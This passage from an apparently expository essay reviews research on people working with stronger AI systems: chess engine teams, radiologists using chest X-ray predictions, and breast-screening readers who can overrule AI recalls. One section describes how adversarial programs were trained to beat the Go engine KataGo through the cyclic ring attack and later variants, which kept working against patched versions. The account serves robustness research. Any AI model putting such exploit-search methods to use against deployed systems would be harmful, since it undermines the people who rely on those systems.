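They then paired Maia with three increasingly strong versions of Leela. With the weakest version, the expert and the trained network still helped the team do better than Leela alone, but with the two stronger versions they did not. Even with those two, the manager that could play out both moves made large gains while rarely choosing Maia's move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a much weaker player is right about a few decisions that matter a lot, and that these are very hard to identify.

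That may overstate what the weaker player knows. Anyone who can play the game out with each of two moves and keep the better result will benefit from almost any second suggestion, even a fairly random one. The experiment also used no human players, and Maia and Leela both chose their moves without looking ahead. It does show that a team can lack a practical way to benefit from its weaker member, even when the potential benefit is large.

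### When the best move is too hard to follow up

One good reason for a weaker player to override an engine is that its best move is best only if the player goes on to find the right replies, and a weaker player may not. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) compared the engine's best move with a move suited to the player, which was the one with the best predicted result if a person with the player's rating played the rest of the game. The predictions came from a model trained on 256 million positions from online games to predict how people of a given rating would play and what result they would get.

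Twenty players took part in a test of 600 games. Each game began just after one of three moves: the one a person had originally played, Stockfish's choice, or the suited move. The player then continued against a model of a human opponent. Among players rated below 2,000, the suited move led to significantly better results than either alternative. In the weakest group, its advantage over Stockfish's choice was more than 35 percentage points. Above 2,000, the suited move and Stockfish's choice did equally well.

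Narayanan and colleagues had selected positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, so the gap is much larger than it would be in ordinary play. In simulations from randomly chosen positions, one move suited to the player improved results more than one Stockfish move did, by a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2,400. The advantage also depended on how often players received help. When the computer chose most of the moves, Stockfish's choices were better because the player had fewer chances to make mistakes afterwards.

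A weak player who turns down the engine's best move because she would not know how to continue may therefore be making a good decision. Her limits are a kind of private information, since an engine that assumes perfect play does not account for them. The experiment does not show that players can make this judgment themselves, because a model chose the moves for them. Her limits also matter only when she, rather than the system, has to handle some of the later steps.

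### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Programs overtook the best human players in the 2010s. In 2022, researchers found that one of the strongest programs could lose to an opponent that played terribly.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go engine then available to the public. The attacker began with random play and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could also look up how KataGo's network was likely to reply to a move. It first found a way to get KataGo to end the game early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this trick and ran the search again.

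The second search produced the *cyclic attack*. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring in time and loses the whole group. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Letting KataGo search longer lowered that rate, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

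Ordinary amateurs can easily beat the attacker, because it otherwise plays Go badly. Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the attack and used it, without computer help, to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding examples of the ring to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but it lost to retrained ones. One won 65% of games against the version from December 2023, and another won 56% against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched deeply. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot legally take one back. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at a lower but still superhuman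 setting.

Tseng and colleagues next alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42% of games against it at a deep search setting. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defence, won 81% at a shallower setting. To test whether the original design caused the weakness, they also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, but the ring attack beat it too. They now suspect the cause is the training method, in which a program plays mostly against itself and so rarely faces unusual strategies.

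The successful attacks mostly varied the size of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it. To a person, these variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the variations in its training but kept losing to new ones. Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to teach a novice to defend against the attack. A weak player who had learned to recognise the ring could therefore have warned a superhuman program of a mistake it was about to make, though she would have lost to it in any normal game.

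She would have needed somebody to tell her about the ring, which was found by a machine search, not by a person reviewing KataGo's games. She would also have had little to do in ordinary play, because KataGo had trained on an enormous number of games against itself, which tends to remove any weakness that comes up often. Her knowledge becomes useful when an opponent deliberately tries to produce the ring, because the error is then no longer rare. In normal games, the break-even condition would allow her almost no false alarms. But KataGo lost nearly every game against the original attacker, so there she could give many mistaken warnings and still do more good than harm.

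## Chest X-rays: radiologists given a more accurate system's predictions

Radiologists have fewer chances than chess players, who see the result of every game, to learn when a system deserves more trust than they do. They often never find out whether a reading was right, because most conditions visible on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors tend to order it only when the X-ray already looks worrying. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how radiologists use a system's predictions, in which 227 professional radiologists received predictions from a system that was more accurate than most of them.

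### The experiment

The radiologists read the X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a hospital group in Vietnam. The experiment had four conditions, in which radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both.

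The system was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each condition. Before starting, the radiologists read about its performance, studied 50 examples of its output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. For each patient, they then gave their own probability that each condition was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area that may be fluid, pus or blood in the lung) and any abnormality of the heart and the central part of the chest.

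Agarwal and colleagues based the correct answers on the judgments of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists read every X-ray together with the clinical history, and a condition counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. By this standard, the system was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The study measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and the system scored 0.85.

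The 78% figure depends heavily on whose judgment is used as the standard. Measured against the consensus of the other participants instead of the expert panel, the system outperformed only 43% of the radiologists. On cases where the panel had a clear view, it outperformed 61%. Both standards are opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses.

### What the predictions and the history changed

With the X-ray alone, a radiologist's probability was on average 22.6 percentage points away from the panel's verdict, which counts as either 0 or 100. This error was 0.3 points larger when radiologists also saw the system's predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under six other ways of setting the standard or adjusting the radiologists' answers, the average effect of seeing the predictions ranged from reducing the error by 0.6 points to increasing it by 1.9. The radiologists had not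 ignored the system, since their probabilities moved about 18% closer to its predictions. As in the pooled experiments on people and AI, people who saw a more accurate system's predictions still did worse than the system.

Seeing the clinical history reduced radiologists' error by 0.9 points, or about 4%. The system did not have the history, so this is evidence that radiologists have useful private information. But the expert panel that set the standard for measuring error had also seen the history, which may explain some of the gain. When the researchers instead used the consensus of participants who had seen only the X-rays as the standard, the history did not reduce error.

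The predictions had almost no effect on average because they helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the system gave a condition less than a 20% chance, its prediction brought radiologists closer to the panel. When its prediction fell in the middle of the range, the radiologists' probability estimates and follow-up decisions both got worse. Very few cases received a prediction above 80%, so there is little evidence about what happens when the system is confident that a condition is present.

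A perfect reasoner would never do worse, on average, after seeing a prediction, so the losses must come from how radiologists combined the predictions with their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors.

### Giving the system too little weight

Both errors are easiest to describe in odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely that evidence is when the condition is present than when it is absent. The researchers modelled a radiologist's final judgment as

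log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the system's prediction)

Here *d* is the weight the radiologist gives her own reading and *b* is the weight she gives the system. Someone who combined the two correctly would give each a weight of 1. In the model that fitted best, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting *automation neglect*.

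Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, and the system's prediction should multiply the odds by 9. The correct probability is about 79%. If she gives her own reading full weight but the system's evidence a weight of 0.26, she multiplies the odds by only 1.8 and arrives at 43%.

A radiologist who gives the system's prediction too little weight adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if she makes only this mistake, and weighs her own reading correctly, she always does at least as well with the system as without it, because whenever the prediction changes her decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. Underweighting can therefore explain why radiologists gained so little from the system, but not why uncertain predictions made them perform worse.

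The size of this error is also less certain than it looks, because people use probability scales differently. A radiologist who writes 70% may be right more or less often than that. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated weights of 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading and 0.60 for the system's, which removed most of the gap. The correction weakened the evidence for the second error less, since the model that includes it still fitted best.

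### Counting the same shadow twice

The second error is to treat the system's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, when both come from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues call this broader form of correlation neglect *signal dependence neglect*. In the earlier example of two flags, it made a doctor too confident, but it can also move her assessment in the wrong direction.

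In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 150 have an airspace opacity that needs follow-up. A faint shadow is visible on the X-rays of 300 patients, 120 of whom have the opacity. A radiologist correctly estimates that each patient with a shadow has a 40% chance of having the opacity. She recommends follow-up only when the chance is above 50%, so she recommends it for none of these patients.

The system examines the same shadows in finer detail. It gives 200 of these patients a 30% chance of having the condition and the other 100 a 60% chance, and both figures are exactly right. Its predictions already reflect the shadow, so the radiologist should adopt them. But if she treats a prediction of 30% as separate evidence, she will compare it with the 15% of all patients who have the condition and conclude that it makes disease more likely. She will then multiply her odds by 2.4, raising her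 estimate from 40% to 62%.

| System's prediction | Patients | With the condition | Radiologist alone | Shadow counted twice | Shadow counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40%, no follow-up | 85%, follow-up | 60%, follow-up |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 40%, no follow-up | 62%, follow-up | 30%, no follow-up |
| About 4% | 700 | 30 | 4%, no follow-up | 1%, no follow-up | 4%, no follow-up |

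Working alone, the radiologist makes 150 wrong decisions, because she misses everyone with the condition. With the system's prediction, she makes 130 if she counts the shadow once and 210 if she counts it twice, so counting it twice makes her do worse with an accurate prediction than with none. Under sign-off, counting it twice would lead her to override the system for the 200 patients in the middle row, and she would be wrong about 140 of them.

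The real radiologists behaved similarly. When the system gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, whereas someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists report the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed finding. But that would not explain why they lowered their estimates when the system was confident that a condition was absent.

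To test the explanation further, they sorted the readings by how double-counting should affect the radiologist. In 22.5% of readings it should push her the wrong way, and the predictions added 4.2 points of error. In 52.4% it should push her the right way but possibly too far, and the predictions added 3.2 points. In the other 25.1% it should push her the right way without overshooting, and the predictions removed 9.5 points. Across all readings, these effects almost cancel out, which matches the overall result.

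This test has a weakness because the sorting depends on the radiologist's own reading without the system. A radiologist who gives an unusually high or low probability once will tend to give a more moderate one next time, with or without help, so some of the differences between the groups may be due to chance. The researchers also chose their method of comparing the models after registering their plan for the experiment. The finding that uncertain predictions do harm doesn't depend on either choice, because it appears when the researchers sort cases by the system's prediction alone.

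The two errors can also offset each other. In the example above, a radiologist who counts the shadow twice but gives the system a weight of only 0.26 would reach 46% for the middle group and 54% for the top group, and all her decisions would match a perfect reasoner's. Persuading her to trust the system more, without teaching her about the overlap, would make her decisions worse.

### Assigning each case to the radiologist or the system

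If seeing a prediction often makes a radiologist's reading worse, a hospital might do better by giving each case to either the radiologist or the system. Agarwal and colleagues used the system's prediction for each case to calculate whether the system alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the prediction should decide it. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and treated the system as free. They estimated from the participants' follow-up decisions that a typical radiologist considers a false alarm about half as bad as a missed condition.

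For airspace opacity, the system should decide almost every case if a missed condition costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the radiologist should take over more of the cases in which the system is uncertain, up to about 51% of all cases. She should read most of these without seeing the system's prediction. When the system is confident that a condition is absent, its predictions help her, but the system alone performs better than she does with them. The division of cases that produces the fewest costly errors also saves about $4.90 of the radiologist's time per patient, compared with having her read every case unaided.

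The paper concludes that, in most cases, either the radiologist or the system should decide alone, rather than the radiologist deciding with the system's predictions. This is a reason not to require a radiologist to sign off on every output. Radiologists would still decide about half the cases when missing a condition is very harmful.

The conclusion would change if radiologists learned to combine their own readings with the system's correctly. A radiologist who did this perfectly should see the predictions in most cases once a missed condition costs much more than $100, although the system should decide 21% of cases alone even at a cost of $10,000. The experiment did not test whether training could bring radiologists closer to this standard. They never learned the panel's verdicts, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes.

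Two simplifications also make the calculation hard to apply directly. It deals with one condition at a time, but the system may be confident about a patient's lungs and uncertain about her heart. It also assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment, but radiologists who received only the cases the system was uncertain about would know this and might start to see disease more often. Trials in breast screening (described in the next section) have tested related ways of dividing the work on real patients.

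If a more accurate system was uncertain less often, even fewer cases would probably go to the radiologist, and she would get less practice on ordinary ones.

### Which radiologists benefit

Although the average effect was close to zero, 48% of the radiologists improved with the predictions. A hospital that could identify them in advance could give the predictions only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify such radiologists, using data on 140 participants in the same experiment and all 15 conditions for which the system gave predictions.

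The researchers first divided the radiologists into two halves by how much they had actually benefited. The top half reduced their error by about 0.47 points on a 100-point scale, and the bottom half increased theirs by 0.36. The researchers then used years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to predict who would benefit. The group with the higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09, so the prediction did not identify the radiologists who benefited more.

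Yu and colleagues showed that chance could explain why skill initially appeared to be a better predictor of who benefits from the system, with weaker radiologists gaining more. A radiologist who happens to misread several X-rays without help will look unskilled, then seem to improve when she rereads them with the system. When they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship between the two was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were better without the system mostly remained better with it.

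Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reached a different conclusion from the data on all 227 radiologists. He also kept the patients separate, but he counted how often each radiologist's probability estimate was on the correct side of 50%, and he accounted for calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. By this measure, average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the predictions. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated gained 0.49 points more.

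This makes sense, because a person who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer. But the result depends on the sample and the measure. Neither relationship was significant in a group of 140 radiologists that approximates the one Yu and colleagues studied, and the link with calibration disappeared when Martin measured calibration in more detail. The evidence supports choosing reviewers by testing them with the actual system more than by any shortcut. In chess, too, ordinary ratings did not show who would play well with an engine.

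The size of the system's error was a clearer predictor of whether its predictions helped. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points, although this happened in only 371 readings. Some of this harm is unavoidable, since even a perfect reasoner who gives a system any weight will sometimes be misled by it. But reviewers are there to catch these errors, and on average the radiologists were more likely to adopt them.

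### Newer systems and everyday use

CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave only a probability, without reasons. A system that also gave reasons might reduce double-counting, because the radiologist could see which features of the image it had already used. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-4, a language model that can also analyse images, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases from CT and MRI scans, alone or with one of three kinds of advice.

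Radiologists who received a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone. Accuracy rose by 5 points with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation and by 2.5 points with a list of five possible diagnoses, but neither gain was statistically significant. The list was also the most harmful format when its first suggestion was wrong. Radiologists adopted that suggestion in at least 63% of such cases, compared with about 30% for a wrong diagnosis that came with step-by-step reasoning.

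But the advice differed in quality as well as form. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. When Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the advantage of the explanations was no longer significant. GPT-4 is also now an old model, and the study did not test whether explanations reduce double-counting.

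In these studies, as in most of the earlier experiments, people used the system's predictions as advice rather than signing off on its answers. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing review in one part of their experiment, where 35 radiologists read 50 X-rays unaided and then read them again with the predictions. The average effect of the predictions was no different from that in the rest of the experiment, so forming an opinion first did not solve the problem. But these radiologists still had to give their own answer for every patient and could not simply let the system's answer stand.

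Radiologists' reliance on a system may also change over years of use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Some radiologists still rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. Death rates among patients stayed about the same.

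The radiologists may have learned from experience that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which, because they have no independent diagnosis for each scan. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software did not report, neither the radiologists nor the software reported one in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. This only hints that the first diagnosis was wrong, because treatment may have cleared the clot in the meantime.

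## Breast screening: readers who can overrule the system

Breast screening is a closer test of sign-off than the chest X-ray experiment, because researchers have let readers overrule a system's decision to call a woman back for tests. Researchers can also judge accuracy more reliably, because many of the cancers that readers miss are found within a few years.

### Double reading and arbitration

The British health service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two trained readers examine the images, and each decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. Some centres send a case to *arbitration* only when the readers disagree, while others do so whenever at least one reader wants a recall. The arbitrators review the images and the first two readers' notes, then make the final decision.

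Britain has too few radiologists, so replacing one of the two readers with software is attractive. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested how arbitration would then work. They took the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, most of them screened in 2016, and kept the 45,602 whose images the software could process and whose records were clear. Each woman counted in both arms of the study. The human arm used the decisions of her two original readers. In the AI arm, a Google system replaced the second reader.

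Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, following each centre's usual rules. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the system had drawn around suspicious areas. They did not see its scores, so a box around something barely suspicious looked the same as a box around an obvious tumour. The arbitrators' decisions had no effect on the women's care.

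The researchers knew which 723 women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram. Screening had found 352 of the cancers at the time. Another 136 were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between screenings after a normal result, and 235 were *next-round cancers*, found at the following screening three years later. The original readers had missed or dismissed any interval and next-round cancers that were visible, so a sensitivity of around 50% is normal by this standard.

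### Where the system was better and where it was not

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared the same system with human readers before any arbitration, using data from 115,973 women at five screening services. The system identified 54.1% of the women with cancer, and the first human reader identified 43.7%. The system also flagged a quarter of the women who later had interval cancers and a quarter of those with next-round cancers.

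The system wrongly flagged slightly more of the healthy women than the first reader did, with a specificity of 94.3% against 95.2%. Because 98% of the women had no cancer, this difference was enough to give the first reader higher overall accuracy, at about 94.3% against 93.6%.

The comparison also depended on whether a woman had been screened before. Among women attending for the first time, the system recalled 7.1% and found at least as many cancers as the first reader, who recalled 11.8%. Among women with earlier mammograms, the system recalled more than the readers did. Readers can compare a new image with an old one, but this system used only the new one.

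The system also didn't always mark the cancer's location correctly. In the London data, it recalled 27% of the women with interval cancers but marked the right spot in only 16%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 29% and 15%. The system was better than the readers at picking out women with cancer, especially women whose cancers would otherwise surface later, and this was the only respect in which it outperformed the arbitrators. It was no better at avoiding recalls of healthy women, and it didn't reliably locate these later cancers.

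### What arbitration removed

Warren and colleagues counted a woman as recalled before arbitration if either reader, human or software, recommended recalling her. The table shows the share of each group that got the right decision before and after arbitration.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer (specificity) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
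| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

In the AI arm, arbitration spared many healthy women an unnecessary recall, but it also discarded most of the early warnings. Going by the percentages, it avoided about 3,860 false recalls and missed 117 cancers: 24 that the original screening had found, 32 interval cancers and 61 next-round cancers. That is about 33 false recalls avoided for each cancer missed, compared with about 42 in the human arm.

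The arbitrators avoided 33 false recalls for each cancer they dismissed. A false recall means more imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and some anxious days or weeks. A dismissed cancer may mean a diagnosis up to three years later, although some of these cancers may have been too small for further tests to find. If the average dismissed cancer does more than 33 times as much harm as the average false recall, recalling everyone whom either reader picked out would have done less harm than arbitration. The study did not measure these harms.

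The arbitrators overruled the system's recall decision for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, and for 93 women who had cancer. About 96% of these overrides were therefore right, far more than the half needed to raise accuracy, so this was substantive review by a wide margin. Judging the overrides by harm means weighing about 25 avoided false recalls against each correct recall overruled.

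The two arms performed almost identically, and Warren and colleagues concluded that the AI arm was no worse than the human one. Once people had reviewed its recalls, the system did not find cancers earlier. The AI arm needed half as many initial readings but 53% more arbitrations. If each arbitration takes five times as long as an initial reading, total reading time still fell by about 40%, even after allowing for the women whose images the software could not process.

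### The 93 overruled recalls

The arbitrators decided against recalling 93 women with cancer whom the system had flagged for recall. The original screening had found the cancer in 13 of these women. The other 80 had interval or next-round cancers, which are harder to see.

Specialists outside the study had marked the true position of the cancer for 84 of the 93. The system's boxes compared with those positions as follows:

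- For 24 women, the system had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- For 20, it had marked the cancer but had also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- Four had more than one cancer, and it had marked one but missed another.
- For 36, it had marked only the wrong places.

In the last group, the system was right that the woman had cancer but seems to have marked the wrong area. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue inside the box had good grounds for dismissing the mark. A recall might still have found the cancer, since further tests can cover more than the marked area, but it might also have ended with an all-clear for the wrong spot. Without those 36 cases, the ratio improves to about 40 false recalls avoided for each correct recall overruled.

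Even where the box was in the right place, the arbitrators often had a reason to doubt it. About 75% of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram on file, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. The readers said the earlier images had affected their decision in about two-thirds of these cases. They may have seen that the suspicious area looked the same three years before and concluded it was harmless.

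That is usually a sensible conclusion. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed Norwegian mammograms that two other systems had scored among the most suspicious 5%, all from women who stayed free of cancer for years afterwards. Around 70% of the marked areas were calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are common in healthy breasts. Two radiologists rated 93% of the mammograms as normal when they had earlier images to compare, but only 58% when they did not. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, which probably made them more likely to rate the mammograms as normal, but that applied equally with and without earlier images.

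The earlier images gave the arbitrators information the AI lacked, which seems to have helped, as they correctly overruled it 2,307 times. But earlier images can also mislead when a cancer has changed too little to notice. The arbitrators had little else to help them decide, because the AI's boxes came without scores or reasons. The overruled cancer cases also had an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, against 0.12 for women without cancer. Before the study, the readers had watched a ten-minute video and worked through 100 examples with the answers, but only one of the 22 had used AI before. In addition, 93% of the arbitrations concerned women without cancer, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

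The arbitrators could only recall a woman or send her home for three years. Of the 2,400 women they sent home against the system's recommendation, 3.9% were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, more than twice the share in the whole study. Most of these women did not need a recall, but as a group they were at higher risk. Warren and colleagues mention alternatives, including additional imaging and earlier follow-up for some women. With either option, a disagreement between the arbitrators and the system would lead to further checks instead of an override.

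### A colleague's warning and a system's warning

The arbitrators dismissed most early warnings in both arms, so distrust of the system does not fully explain the loss. But they dismissed a larger share in the AI arm. In the human arm, there were 51 recalls for interval and next-round cancers before arbitration, and the arbitrators upheld 21 (41%). In the AI arm, they upheld 31 of 124 (25%). The extra cancers the system picked out may have been harder to see, or the readers may have trusted its boxes less than a colleague's notes.

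A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD points to the second explanation. Two radiologists and a system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently, and any case that one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion among radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results. When only one radiologist had flagged a case, the discussion led to a recall 14.2% of the time, and 3.4% of the recalled women had cancer. When only the system had flagged it, the figures were 4.6% and 22%.

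A stricter filter normally produces a higher share of cancers among the cases that pass it, so the gap between 22% and 3.4% does not by itself show bias. Multiplying each percentage by the share of flags the radiologists acted on gives about 10 cancers found per 1,000 cases that only the system flagged, and about 5 per 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged. The system's flags therefore led to roughly twice as many cancers found per case, even though the radiologists acted on them a third as often. These figures cannot show how many cancers the radiologists missed among the flags they dismissed.

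*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the second reader's behaviour from the quality of the first reading. Four radiologists in France each acted as second reader for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came from an AI system for a random half of the cases and from one of five other radiologists for the rest. The first reader's marks looked the same either way. For half of the cases, again chosen at random, the second reader was told whether the system or a radiologist had made them.

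This system found about as many cancers as the radiologists who served as first readers but raised far more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5% against 84.5%. So final accuracy was lower when the system read first, at 80.8% against 85.0%. But after accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the system had read first. The second readers were better at correcting the system's errors than a colleague's, mainly by rejecting false alarms. Telling them whether the system or a colleague had made the marks raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

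The same scrutiny led the second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the system had correctly marked, though they dismissed none that a human first reader had correctly marked. In six of the 13 cases, they did not know that the marks came from software, so prejudice against machines cannot fully explain the dismissals. Perhaps the system's boxes fitted the tumours badly, or its correct marks were hard to pick out among the false ones. Among the system's false alarms, the second readers rejected 63% of the marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign lumps.

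The sample had a far higher proportion of women with cancer than ordinary screening does, and the readers had no earlier images, so the rates would not carry over to a clinic. The direction of the result matches the other two studies, in that readers who are sceptical of a system remove many of its false alarms and some of its best findings.

### Letting the system decide how many people look

MASAI, another Swedish trial, instead used the system to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. As Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains, one radiologist then read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked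 suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The final results appeared in January 2026 in a paper by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With the system | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

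According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Cancers found in the next screening round don't count as misses, which is one reason the figures are much higher than the London ones.

The fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that screening with the system was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Screening found roughly 75 more cancers, while there were 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest would presumably have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused harm.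 In the system's favour, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which can spread, and not for those still confined to where they began.

Sending some mammograms to one reader instead of two saves time, but it doesn't explain why the radiologists found more cancers than a control group in which every mammogram had two readers. The gain probably came from how the radiologists used the system's marks, or from knowing that a mammogram had a high score. Like the London arbitrators, they were free to disregard the system, but they may have disregarded its warnings less often, for several reasons.

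In London, arbitrators often had to weigh the system's warning against a colleague's verdict of "normal", and they could dismiss the warning with a single decision. A high score in MASAI could not be dismissed this way because it brought in a second radiologist, and both had to read the mammogram even if one of them thought the system unreliable. The highest scores also gather many of the cancers into a small share of the mammograms, so a mark on one of these is more likely to be right than a mark on an ordinary mammogram. A mistakenly high score leads to one extra reading, so it is reasonable to tolerate many of them.

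A mistakenly low score is more dangerous, because one fewer radiologist then reads the mammogram of a woman who has cancer. The results suggest that this did not happen often enough to outweigh the gains. The radiologists may also have counted the same shadow twice, as in the chest X-ray experiment, but false alarms did not increase overall.

This explanation is partly a guess. MASAI introduced the scores and the marks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. MASAI also differed from the London study in its software and in how often women came for screening. Nobody has randomly assigned women to one design or the other.

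### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme, the software in effect checked the radiologist's reading, reversing the usual order of review. In suspicious cases, a radiologist using the software first read the mammogram without help. If she called it normal but the system had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look and prompted her to reconsider, though she still made the decision.

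*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of these alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group. The system rated 3,959 mammograms as highly suspicious. In 2,233 of these cases, a radiologist had called the mammogram normal and saw the alert. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Thus 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group.

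Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly overstated, because German screening also uses two readers, and the second might have caught some of them. Still, the alerts were far more productive than the recalls the London arbitrators had to judge. The German system issued them for only about 1.5% of mammograms, while the London system recommended recalling about 7% of the women without cancer. The German system also used earlier mammograms when it had them, which removed one of the London readers' main reasons for doubt.

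The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. It will take two or three years of follow-up to know whether they spared these women unnecessary tests or repeated the mistake made in the 93 overruled recalls.

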